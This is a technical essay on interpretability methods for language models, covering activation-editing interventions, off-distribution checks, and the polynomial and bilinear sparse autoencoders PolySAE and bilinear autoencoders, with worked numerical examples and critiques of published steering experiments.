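*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a swap along a single direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. The direction combines two parts, one that varies between inputs but has no influence on the output, and one that influences the output but hardly varies. The swap carries variation from the first part into the second, which then changes the output.

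An engineer who only wants to control the output may accept an edit that works through a hidden pathway, but a researcher can't use such an edit to show that the model itself uses the latent in this way.

### Training interventions to stay close

Grant and colleagues address this with the *counterfactual latent loss*, where "latent" means a whole activation. For each intervention, they average natural activations that already have the properties the edit should produce. The loss is half the squared distance between the edited activation and this average, minus half their cosine similarity. They add this loss to the DAS training objective with an adjustable weight.

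On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small weights on the loss reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of interventions that gave the predicted output. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with a modified version of the loss alone reduced divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 0.9988, compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS. Across 30 training runs, those with more divergence did worse on classes they hadn't been trained on (R² = 0.73). The runs also used different losses, so divergence may not be the only reason.

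They point out that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The loss also requires natural examples of the intended result, and none exist for a latent clamped to ten times its maximum.

### What a curved decoder gains and risks

If the manifold is curved, a nonlinear decoder could follow it where a straight edit cannot. Suppose natural activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the decoder has one latent, the angle θ:

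D(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

A straight edit from 0 degrees, (1, 0), towards 90 degrees, (0, 1), passes through the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and so lies well inside the unit circle. Changing the angle to 45 degrees instead gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. The advantage of changing the angle grows when the experimenter overshoots the 90-degree target. Going twice as far as the target along the straight line leads to (−1, 2), with length 2.24, but doubling the angle to 180 degrees gives (−1, 0), which is still on the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that curved paths also keep language-model outputs closer to natural ones.

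The risk comes from reconstruction error. Suppose the activation is x = (1, 0.2), and the dictionary encodes it as 0 degrees and decodes it as (1, 0). The error is (0, 0.2). If the experimenter sets the angle to 90 degrees and adds only the difference to x, so that the error stays in, the result is:

x + D(90°) − D(0°) = (1, 0.2) + (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1.2)

The error points along the circle at (1, 0), where the circle runs vertically, but straight outwards at (0, 1), where it runs horizontally. The edited activation is therefore 0.2 outside the circle, while the original was only about 0.02 outside. This couldn't happen on a straight line, because an error along the line stays along it wherever the edit moves the activation.

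Replacing the activation with D(90°) = (0, 1) would avoid the problem but discard the error, which may contain real information. Here x was at about 11 degrees, and the error contains the part of the angle that the encoder missed. A better option is to rotate the error by 90 degrees too, which gives (−0.2, 1) and keeps the activation within 0.02 of the circle. This works because we know the rotation that carries one part of the circle to another, but a general decoder provides no such rule for most directions in activation space.

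The carried-over error can be large, as it was in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector, so if the model had produced the edited activation itself, the dictionary would probably have made a different error. Carrying over the old error is therefore an approximation, even with a linear decoder.

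### Codes the decoder never saw

The circle decoder is exact at every angle, but a learned decoder has fitted only the codes in its training data. Take a polynomial decoder with θ in radians:

D(θ) = (1 − θ²/2, θ − θ³/6)

Between 0 and 30 degrees, the nonlinear decoder's output stays within 0.004 of the correct point on the circle. At 180 degrees, its output is (−3.93, −2.03), which has length 4.43. If all the training data came from the first 30 degrees, the reconstruction error would not reveal this problem. A linear decoder also extrapolates, but only along a fixed direction.

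A combination of latents can also be new even when each latent is within its usual range. Evidence from a linear decoder suggests that the combination also affects how the model responds. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) moved real activations gradually towards various targets and recorded the step at which the final layer changed most sharply. On average, this was step 41.1 when the targets were real activations and step 52.5 when they were random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

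They then built synthetic targets from SAE latents. When they swapped each active latent for another that fires about as often, the average was 49.6, closer to the value for random points than to the value for real activations. When they also preserved the angle between each latent's decoder direction and the strongest latent's, the average fell to 43.5. Small changes around real activations barely affect the final layer, but even these better targets lacked this property.

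Extrapolation and carried-over error need different fixes. Extrapolation can occur even when the original reconstruction is perfect, and carried-over error can do damage even at a familiar code, as at 90 degrees on the circle. To help tell which one is responsible, an experimenter can examine D(z′) by itself. If D(z′) is close to natural activations but x + D(z′) − D(z) is not, the carried-over error is the likely cause. If D(z′) is already far from them, the problem is the code or the decoder.

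### Checking an edited activation

Three common checks give different answers on the circle:

| Activation | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to the circle | Angle after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 0° |
| Straight midpoint, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 45° |
| Angle set to 45°, (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0 | 45° |
| Angle set to 90°, error carried over, (0, 1.2) | 1.70 | 0.20 | 90° |

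The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point is from the mean, scaled by how much the data varies in each direction. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is the square root of (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). It suits data shaped like an ellipse, and *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses it with a model in which points at the same distance are equally likely. Activations that lie on a circle break that assumption. The midpoint of a straight line between two of them scores as more typical than any natural activation, and the center, where there are no activations, has a distance of zero. Giglemiani and colleagues' experiment shows the same weakness in a real model, because GPT-2 responded differently to random points than to real activations with the same mean and covariance.

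*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying the models that score answers during training. The library flags edits that lie far from ordinary activations by Mahalanobis distance, then classifies a flagged edit as harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But a natural mechanism can also have a large effect, and effect size depends partly on how the experimenter chose the edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that swapping one learned direction just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire activation. Across their tests, most such excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective.

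Distance to the nearest natural activations detects both bad points on the circle. Measuring it in a language model requires a large sample, because in thousands of dimensions even a natural activation may be far from its nearest neighbor. An edited activation's distance therefore needs to be compared with the distances of natural activations outside the sample. Grant and colleagues also use a local version of principal component analysis, which fits a flat patch to a point's neighbors and measures the point's distance from that patch.

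Simpler comparisons can be too coarse. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and concludes that they stayed within natural variation. But 95% of the natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a similarity above 0.99 doesn't show that the edits stayed within that variation. The same study has a more convincing control, in which edits at a neighboring token position moved activations about as far off distribution but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence.

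Re-encoding passes the edited activation back through the encoder to see whether the clamped value survives. If the experimenter clamps a latent to 5 and the encoder then returns 1, the edit fails the check. The check can miss any departure that the encoder ignores. In the circle example, an encoder that depends only on the angle returns exactly 45 and 90 degrees for the two off-circle points, so both pass.

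This check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the manifold. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a decoder direction can match the right feature even if the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* traces some errors in the latents to unstable interaction between encoder and decoder, and adds a training term that encourages consistent latents. A stricter check would look at the whole code, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) does in a toy model by encoding the sum of two known features and testing whether exactly the expected latents become active.

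None of these checks directly tests whether an edit works through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such a test by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. The interventions swapped or shifted activations without using a dictionary.

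Liu and Chen scored each check by how often it ranked an intervention that succeeded through a planted pathway as more suspicious than one that succeeded through the real mechanism, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", nearest-neighbor and local distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so interventions that used the planted pathway tended to look more natural than genuine ones. They suggest that a small push can trigger a planted pathway, while the real mechanism often needs a larger one. On a subject–verb agreement task, these distances never scored above 0.62. The Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across models and tasks.

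Examining later neurons worked better. Their own test forces these neurons back into the range they have on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of neurons helped in several cases but failed in others.

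In unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions as relying heavily on out-of-range neurons. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose to about 30% on subject–verb agreement. The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring, because the test detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

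## PolySAE: a decoder with interaction terms

PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is a sparse autoencoder with a polynomial decoder. The decoder is nonlinear, but its formula is short enough to work out exactly what an edit adds. The researchers designed PolySAE to represent compounds such as "Starbucks", which contains "star" and names a coffee company but means more than "star" and "coffee" together. A linear dictionary can give the name its own latent, which hides the link to coffee, or add a star direction to a coffee direction, which would fit any text that mentions both. In PolySAE, two latents that are active together can contribute a vector that neither contributes alone.

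Koromilas and colleagues write in their summary for the conference that these learned combinations can steer a model's output. But their steering test leaves the combinations out, so it doesn't support that claim.

### The decoder

PolySAE keeps the encoder of an ordinary SAE. In the simplest version, the encoder computes a value for each latent, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(ReLU(Wx + a))

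The main experiments use 16,384 latents with K = 64.

The decoder adds products of latents to the usual weighted sum. The obvious way to do this would be to learn one vector for every pair, but 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs. With 768 entries per vector, as in GPT-2 small, that would take about 100 billion parameters. Koromilas and colleagues instead compute the products in a small subspace that all latents share. Each latent i has a learned vector uᵢ, and the decoder first adds these up:

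p = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ

For GPT-2 small, p has 768 entries, and only the first 64 take part in products. Write q for those 64 entries and vᵢ for the first 64 entries of uᵢ. The decoder is then:

D(z) = b₀ + C₁p + λ₂C₂(q ∗ q) + λ₃C₃(q ∗ q ∗ q)

Here b₀ is the constant offset, ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ map the results back to activation space. The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ weight the quadratic and cubic parts. If both are zero, the decoder is linear, with directions dᵢ = C₁uᵢ.

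Because q is a sum over latents, multiplying it by itself produces a product for every pair. The quadratic part therefore consists of two kinds of term:

- zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ for each pair of latents, where bᵢⱼ = 2λ₂C₂(vᵢ ∗ vⱼ) is the pair's *interaction vector*
- zᵢ²sᵢ for each latent, where sᵢ = λ₂C₂(vᵢ ∗ vᵢ) is its *self-term*

PolySAE multiplies latents together, whereas each latent in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) is a quadratic function of the activation.

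The shared subspace saves a lot of memory. PolySAE has only about 3% more parameters than a linear SAE on GPT-2 small, and training takes about 20% longer. But sharing also constrains the interactions. All 134 million interaction vectors lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace, and a latent's vᵢ determines its interactions with every other latent. Training therefore can't adjust how "coffee" combines with "star" without also changing how "coffee" combines with many other latents.

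### What a shift adds

Shifting latent i by an amount t changes p by tuᵢ and q by tvᵢ. Subtracting the decoder's output before the shift from its output afterwards leaves three parts:

- Linear: tdᵢ
- Quadratic: t · (the sum of zⱼbᵢⱼ over all other latents j) + (2tzᵢ + t²)sᵢ
- Cubic: λ₃C₃(3t q ∗ q ∗ vᵢ + 3t² q ∗ vᵢ ∗ vᵢ + t³ vᵢ ∗ vᵢ ∗ vᵢ)

Here z and q denote values before the shift. The same formulas cover clamping the latent to c, with t = c − zᵢ, and ablating it, with t = −zᵢ.

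The linear part is the same in every context. The first quadratic term is proportional to t, but its direction depends on which other latents are active and how strongly. The second quadratic term depends only on the latent's own starting value and the size of the shift. The cubic part includes products of two other latents, so a third latent can alter how "star" and "coffee" interact. With 64 latents active, an edit to one of them can change 63 pair terms and 1,953 triple terms.

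The parts also grow at different rates. Suppose a latent is at zero and an experimenter clamps it to ten times its usual maximum, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Compared with a clamp to the usual maximum, the linear part is 10 times as large, the t² part of the self-term is 100 times as large, and the t³ part is 1,000 times as large. If the t³ part were 5% as long as the linear part at the usual maximum, it would be five times as long as the linear part at ten times the maximum.

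Self-terms are hard to avoid in this design. The product vᵢ ∗ vᵢ has no negative entries, so it is zero only if vᵢ is zero, and a latent with vᵢ = 0 doesn't interact with anything. Unless C₂ cancels the product, every latent that interacts with others also has a self-term.

### Star and coffee

Ignore the self-terms and the cubic part for a moment, and suppose that only the star and coffee latents matter. With b as their interaction vector, the decoder is:

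D(z) = b₀ + z_star·d_star + z_coffee·d_coffee + z_star·z_coffee·b

The table lists what each edit to the coffee latent adds to the activation, when that latent starts at 1.

| Edit to coffee | Star at 1 | Star at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | −d_coffee − b | −d_coffee |
| Clamp to 3 | 2d_coffee + 2b | 2d_coffee |

If b stands for "Starbucks", then ablating coffee also removes Starbucks wherever the star latent is active. In a linear dictionary with a separate Starbucks latent, ablating the coffee latent would leave the Starbucks latent in place, so removing coffee from an activation means something different in the two dictionaries.

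Clamping coffee from 1 to 3 strengthens Starbucks in the first column but not in the second. No single latent controls b. To add b to an activation where neither star nor coffee is active, an experimenter has to raise both, which also adds d_star and d_coffee.

With coffee's self-term s restored, ablation also removes one s, while clamping from 1 to 3 adds 8s, because 3² − 1² = 8. If s is a quarter as long as b, the self-term contributes as much to the clamp as the interaction does.

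### Reconstruction, probing and learned interactions

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with linear SAEs on four models, from GPT-2 small to the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using three rules for choosing the active latents on each model. PolySAE's mean squared reconstruction error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. On GPT-2 small with the TopK rule, PolySAE's error was 0.55 and the linear SAE's was 0.52.

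The linear decoder is a special case of PolySAE's decoder, so a perfectly trained PolySAE would fit its training data at least as well as an SAE with a linear decoder. PolySAE's errors are slightly higher probably because it is harder to train. Still, these results provide no evidence that the activations contain much pairwise structure that a linear decoder misses. Letting more than 64 entries take part in products didn't lower the error on GPT-2 small either.

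PolySAE had a clearer advantage in probing. For each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a review's sentiment, the researchers chose the latent that differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on its value alone. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher for PolySAE in all twelve comparisons, by about 8 points overall. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 small and 3 on Gemma 2. When the classifier used five latents, the overall gap narrowed by 2.7 points, so the linear SAEs seem to hold some of the same information spread over more latents.

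The classifier behind these scores uses only the code, not the decoder's output. The scores show that PolySAE's latents are better detectors, but a latent that detects a concept well may still steer poorly, as Tan and colleagues found with linear dictionaries.

To find out what the interaction terms had learned, Koromilas and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of latents interacts in GPT-2 small, using the length of the pair's interaction vector. They then counted how often both latents were active at the same token in a million web documents. Interaction strength correlated with co-occurrence at 0.06, while the covariance between a linear SAE's latents correlated with it at 0.82. They conclude that the interaction terms capture how meanings combine, largely independently of how often the latents appear together.

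The two correlations are not comparable, though. Covariance is computed from the latents' values on the same documents, so it tends to rise when two latents are active together more often. Interaction strength depends only on the decoder's weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The correlation of 0.06 is good evidence that the decoder isn't copying co-occurrence frequencies, but it doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful.

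Examples provide more direct evidence of meaning. A latent for surgery and one for transgender topics interact strongly, and both are active in a sentence about gender reassignment surgery. Koromilas and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score how well sentences matched the combination of the two latents' concepts, for about 70,000 pairs with non-negligible interaction strength. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. However, the sentences came from places where both latents were active, so a pair could score highly even without an interaction vector. Scoring pairs with negligible interaction strength would show how often that happens.

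### The steering test

For the steering test, Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-2 small and 27 compound concepts, each linked to two latents. For example, a Canada latent and an oil latent were meant to produce "Keystone", the name of a pipeline. Each concept had 12 prompts, for a total of 324 prompt–concept pairs. While the model wrote its continuation, always taking the most likely next token, they added

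α(dᵢ + dⱼ)

to the residual stream at layer 8, where α is the steering strength. They ran every prompt without steering, with directions from a linear SAE and with directions from PolySAE, and compared how high the target word ranked among the model's predictions.

PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank over no steering in 71.0% of the 324 pairs, and they beat the linear SAE's directions on 21 of the 27 concepts. If the two sets of directions were equally good and the concepts independent, PolySAE would win 21 or more about 0.3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also reports the steering vectors' cosine similarity to a reference direction, which was 0.372 for PolySAE and 0.311 for the SAE (angles of about 68 and 72 degrees). Both are far closer to the reference than random vectors would be in 768 dimensions, and the difference between them is small.

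The published continuations are selected examples, and they are less clear-cut than the totals. On one prompt for Canada and oil, the unsteered model wrote about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. With PolySAE's directions it wrote "Keystone XL", and with the SAE's directions it wrote about the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil, so adding two directions from a linear dictionary was enough to combine the two ideas. Another example pairs shooting with focus and lists "product" as the target. PolySAE's directions changed the launch of an iPhone 6 into the launch of a Galaxy S8, but the unsteered text was already about a product.

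### Linear directions from two decoders

The injected vector contains no interaction vector. If both latents start at zero, raising them to α through PolySAE's own decoder would add:

α(dᵢ + dⱼ) + α²bᵢⱼ + α²(sᵢ + sⱼ) + α · (the sum of zₖ(bᵢₖ + bⱼₖ) over the other active latents k)

and further cubic terms. The experiment kept the first term and dropped everything that distinguishes PolySAE from a linear dictionary. In the Starbucks example, this would mean adding the star and coffee directions without b. In a sense the edit also uses the decoder at the wrong place, since dᵢ is the local direction at the code where every latent is zero, and a TopK encoder with 64 active latents almost never returns that code.

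The test therefore compares linear directions learned with two different decoders. A linear SAE has to find one coffee direction that works as well as possible across all contexts, including Starbucks. If PolySAE's interaction vectors capture what is specific to each context during training, the remaining direction may be purer and steer better. The results fit this explanation, and if it holds up, PolySAE would be a way to find better vectors for ordinary linear steering.

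However, the choice of concepts may have favored PolySAE. The published steering examples use 13 different pairs of latents, all of which also appear in the paper's tables of interactions that PolySAE learned, so PolySAE was already known to have two suitable latents for these concepts. Koromilas and colleagues argue that linear SAEs tend to give a compound its own latent. If so, the linear SAE's best steering vector is often that latent's direction, and the sum of two component directions is a weak baseline.

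The effective steering strength may also have differed between the SAE and PolySAE. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that the length of a sum of unit-length decoder directions depends on the angles between them. For a set of latents in a Qwen model, the sum had length 1.91, so a strength of 500 moved the activation as far as a strength of about 955 would along a single direction. The sum of two directions has length 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are parallel. Koromilas and colleagues give no value for α. Unless the SAE and PolySAE vectors had the same length, part of PolySAE's advantage could have come from moving the activation farther.

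As a control, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* also steers with an unrelated latent at the same strength. In the PolySAE test, such a control would show how much of the 71.0% comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

### Clamping through the polynomial decoder

To test the interaction terms, an experimenter would have to clamp the two latents and add the full polynomial decoder's difference, D(z′) − D(z), at each token. The most informative comparison would use the same PolySAE, the same latents and the same clamped values, and vary only what the experimenter injects:

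- the full difference D(z′) − D(z)
- its linear part, the change in each latent times its direction
- the interaction vector bᵢⱼ alone
- the interaction vector of an unrelated pair

All four vectors should have the same length, and the experiment should be repeated at several lengths. If the full difference steers better than its linear part, the nonlinear terms are useful for steering. If b alone makes "Starbucks" more likely and the unrelated vector doesn't, the label on b is right. The experiment should also include a linear SAE, using the one or two latents that steer best for each concept.

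Ablation would test the prediction in the table above. On text where star and coffee are both active, ablating coffee through the full decoder should reduce the model's tendency to write "Starbucks" more than subtracting d_coffee alone does. Where star is inactive, the two interventions should have nearly the same effect on "Starbucks". Checking whether the edited activations stay near natural ones would also be important, because the self-terms grow quickly with strength.

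Koromilas and colleagues have released their code, and training a PolySAE on GPT-2 small took them 108 minutes on a single GPU.

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports the closest published experiment, which used a 50,000-latent SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B. Claflin trained a second component to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents, using a linear part and a part built from products of latent pairs. Together they reduced the error by 23.4%, but the linear part accounted for 95.5% of the correction. As with PolySAE's reconstruction scores, most of what the SAE missed didn't seem to require products.

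Claflin then trained another SAE on the internal values of the second component and clamped one of its 7,500 features. The effect on the model's word choices showed an interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027), while clamping the linear part showed none. This experiment intervenes on a pathway that contains products of latents, and it includes a linear control. But Claflin had picked the feature because it responded strongly to the same combinations of formality and emotion, so the p-value is weak evidence. The feature also summarizes many latents in the original SAE, so the experiment doesn't show how the products change the effect of clamping one of those latents.

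### Interactions that arise after the decoder

Even a successful experiment would need careful interpretation, because latents can also interact in later layers. Those layers could receive d_star + d_coffee and compute "Starbucks" from the sum. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured the size of such interactions in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of a linear SAE's 16 most active latents from the activation, leaving the rest of it unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They then recorded a behavior, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form.

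They used 256 subsets to fit a model that adds up one effect per latent, and tested its predictions on 128 others. They measure interaction as the share of variance that the best such model leaves unexplained, so a value of 0.05 means that individual effects explain 95% of the variance. The value would be exactly zero if the rest of the network were linear over the tested activations. The median was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, although many of the values were small.

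They also compared the SAE's directions with random rotations of them that span the same subspace and have the same sum. The SAE's own directions left less variance unexplained in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained variance was 0.02 for the SAE's directions and 0.12 for the rotations. Linear dictionaries therefore already find directions whose effects on behavior are nearly additive, at least when an experimenter removes them.

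Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions. In the removal experiments, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. Individual effects alone were much less predictive when Ma and colleagues steered with combined directions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark. There, adding the pair terms raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

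This method could separate the two sources of interaction in PolySAE. An experimenter would remove the same subsets twice, once with the full decoder and once with only its linear part, and estimate the pair terms each time. The terms from the linear run reflect only the later layers, and the difference between the runs shows what the interaction vectors contribute. Ma and colleagues' results also suggest a simpler alternative for anyone who mainly wants to predict what a combination of latents will do. They kept the linear decoder and modelled the interactions in the measured behavior.

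## Bilinear autoencoders: latents that are quadratic in the activation

PolySAE multiplies latents, whereas a bilinear autoencoder multiplies entries of the activation. Each of the bilinear autoencoder's latents measures a pattern of products between those entries, and the decoder reconstructs the products rather than the activation. This helps the autoencoder find curved and multi-dimensional structure but makes steering awkward, because an edited code decodes to a matrix rather than a vector that can be put back into the model.

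Dooms and Gauderis described an early version of the bilinear autoencoder in a 2025 workshop paper, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. They developed it further with Wiggins and Oramas in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (May 2026). Neither paper edits a latent while a model runs, so the effect of an edit has to be derived from the formulas.

### Quadratic latents

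A latent in an ordinary SAE starts from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A quadratic latent is a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries:

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix of learned weights, one for each pair. The products themselves form the matrix xxᵀ. For x = (2, 3), its rows are (4, 6) and (6, 9). The decoder rebuilds this matrix from the same Wᵢ that the encoder uses:

D(z) = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₘWₘ

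The decoder maps codes to matrices linearly, so raising latent i by t adds tWᵢ to its output regardless of the other latents' values. The nonlinearity appears only when an experimenter converts the matrix back into an activation.

The smallest model in the 2026 experiments has activations with 1,024 entries, so xxᵀ has about a million. The researchers avoid building it by expanding the squared reconstruction error into

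zᵀKz − 2|z|² + |x|⁴

where K holds the inner products between the Wᵢ. Training then needs only the latents, K and the length of x.

The encoder has no ReLU or TopK step to set latents to exactly zero. Instead, a penalty pushes each latent toward a learned resting value on most inputs. That value need not be zero, so setting a latent to zero may not switch it off. Clamping the latent to its resting value would be closer to ablation in an ordinary SAE.

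### Atomic and composite latents

The simplest quadratic latent is *atomic*. It has a single direction w, so W = wwᵀ and z = (w · x)². The latent is high when the activation x is far along w in either direction, and low in between. An ordinary SAE latent is active in only one direction.

A latent that responds to both w and −w is efficient if the model uses them for the same concept, but the two directions can also represent different concepts. One of the latents that Dooms and Gauderis plotted without hand-picking had words such as "world" and "global" on one side of its subspace and "believe" and "think" on the other. Raising such a latent could push the model towards either group of words.

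The 2026 paper proves that atomic latents are far more selective than linear ones, but the gap comes from the choice of threshold. For random activations of length 1 with 1,024 entries, (w · x)² exceeds 0.5 about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w · x does. A linear latent with its threshold raised to 0.71 would fire half as often as the atomic one, which also fires when w · x is below −0.71.

A *composite* latent is a weighted sum of several atoms:

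W = c₁w₁w₁ᵀ + c₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …

When a composite latent has two perpendicular directions with equal positive weights, its value is the squared length of the activation's projection onto the plane they span, so the latent is constant on circles. Unequal positive weights give ellipses, or ellipsoids if there are more directions. Weights of opposite sign give hyperbolas or hyperboloids, and a latent of this kind can detect one direction in the absence of another. In the experiments, 0.1% of the possible weights were nonzero, or about 16 atoms per composite on average. A third version, called quadratic, removes this limit.

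They argue that one composite latent can capture a circle, whereas a linear SAE needs at least two latents. The composite identifies the plane that contains the circle, but its value is the same at every point on the circle. If the days of the week lay on that circle, the latent could detect that a text mentions a day but not distinguish Monday from Thursday. Clamping it would change the radius but would not specify which day.

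### What the autoencoders reconstruct

The researchers trained all three versions on every second layer of Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. Results on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with about 1 billion parameters were in line with this, although the errors on Llama were much higher. Each version includes the more restricted ones as special cases, so this order is expected if training succeeds. The results show that the extra freedom helps reconstruction, but not that the model's concepts have these shapes.

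On most layers, the bilinear autoencoders also had lower error than a linear SAE with 32 active latents. Since the SAE reconstructs x, Dooms and Gauderis converted its error to the error in xxᵀ, which is roughly twice as large. This makes the units comparable, but the sparsity still differs because nothing limits a bilinear code to 32 active values. When they added a TopK step to a bilinear autoencoder, they needed more than 500 active latents to match their other versions.

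The bilinear decoder also has more freedom in its output than the SAE, because it can return matrices that don't come from a single activation. The researchers don't report how much error remains after converting the matrices back to activations, which is the error that would matter for running the model on those activations.

They projected activations onto the main *eigenvectors* of a latent's W, the perpendicular directions that W only scales, to see what the latent had learned. Five eigenvectors described most composite latents at layer 18 well, while the unrestricted quadratic latents spread over nearly all of their eigenvectors. In the plots for one latent, "drug" fell between coffee, smoking and alcohol. For another, "in" had opposite signs before a time and before a place. For the earlier paper, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and found nonlinear structure in roughly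 half.

The projections are linear, so the structure in the plots exists in the activations and isn't an artefact of a curved decoder. But the plots don't show that later layers use this structure. Individual latents also vary between autoencoders. Versions that differed only in their sparsity penalty shared just 15–50% of their latent-level structure, although overall agreement was above 90% when the penalties were similar. An edit that depends on one particular latent may therefore not work after the autoencoder is retrained.

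### From an edited matrix back to an activation

Suppose an experimenter shifts a latent by t and carries over the reconstruction error, as with a linear SAE. The edited matrix is

X′ = xxᵀ + tW

To run the model on the edited matrix X′, the experimenter needs an activation y with yyᵀ = X′. Such a y exists only if all the rows of X′ are multiples of a single row and the diagonal has no negative entries. For a nonzero activation x and an atomic latent, adding twwᵀ breaks this condition unless w is parallel to x, so X′ usually corresponds to no activation.

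An obvious fix is to take the activation whose product matrix is closest to X′ in squared distance. If the largest eigenvalue λ of X′ is positive, this activation is √λ·v or −√λ·v, where v is the corresponding eigenvector of length 1. The same difficulty arises in phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from measurements that have lost their sign or phase. *Phase Retrieval Without Small-Ball Probability Assumptions* (2016) describes a method that also solves for a matrix and then extracts its leading eigenvector.

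The code does not contain the sign of the activation x, because x and −x have the same product matrix. An unedited code can still determine everything else about x. *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) notes that 2N − 1 squared measurements in generic directions determine a vector with N entries up to its sign. For 1,024 entries, that is 2,047 measurements, and the autoencoders have 8,192 latents. Because the other 8,191 values can already determine x up to its sign, changing one value will usually make it inconsistent with the rest.

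To see what the repair does, let x = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the latent starts at 0. Adding twwᵀ to xxᵀ gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, t).

| Shift t | Rows of the edited matrix | Closest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (1, 0), (0, 0.25) | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | Any vector of length 1 |
| 4 | (1, 0), (0, 4) | (0, 2) or (0, −2) |

At t = 0.25, the edit has no effect, provided the experimenter picks the sign that gives the activation nearer to the original. At 1, there is no unique answer. At 4, the latent reaches its target, but the activation loses its original content, and its sign is ambiguous because (0, 2) and (0, −2) are equally far from the original. Someone turning up the strength would see no change until the activation was suddenly replaced. If w were only nearly perpendicular to x, the transition would be continuous but still steep around t equal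 to the squared length of x.

At t = 0.25, moving to (1, 0.5) would have been a more sensible edit, since it brings the latent to 0.25 and keeps the first entry. But the product matrix of (1, 0.5) has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), and editing a single latent doesn't produce the off-diagonal entries, which are the products of the old content with the new. The squared distance to the edited matrix is therefore 0.5 for (1, 0.5), but only 0.0625 for the unchanged activation. Other latents would also have to change to make (1, 0.5) the closest match.

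Ablation has the same problem. If x = (1, 1), the latent is 1, and setting it to zero gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). The closest activation is about (1.08, 0.67), where the latent is still 0.45.

Appending a constant 1 to every activation before training would preserve the sign. The last column of the product matrix would then contain x, and the experimenter could read the edited activation from there. However, each edit would add a fixed multiple of the last column of W to that activation. A linear decoder makes the same kind of edit, so the quadratic terms would affect only which latents the autoencoder learns.

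### Following the gradient

The experimenter can also skip the decoder and move the activation in the direction that raises the latent fastest. That direction is the gradient, 2Wx, and a step of size η gives

x′ = x + 2ηWx

The result is always a single activation, and the direction depends on x. For an atomic latent, the gradient is 2(w · x)w, which points along w or −w depending on the sign of w · x.

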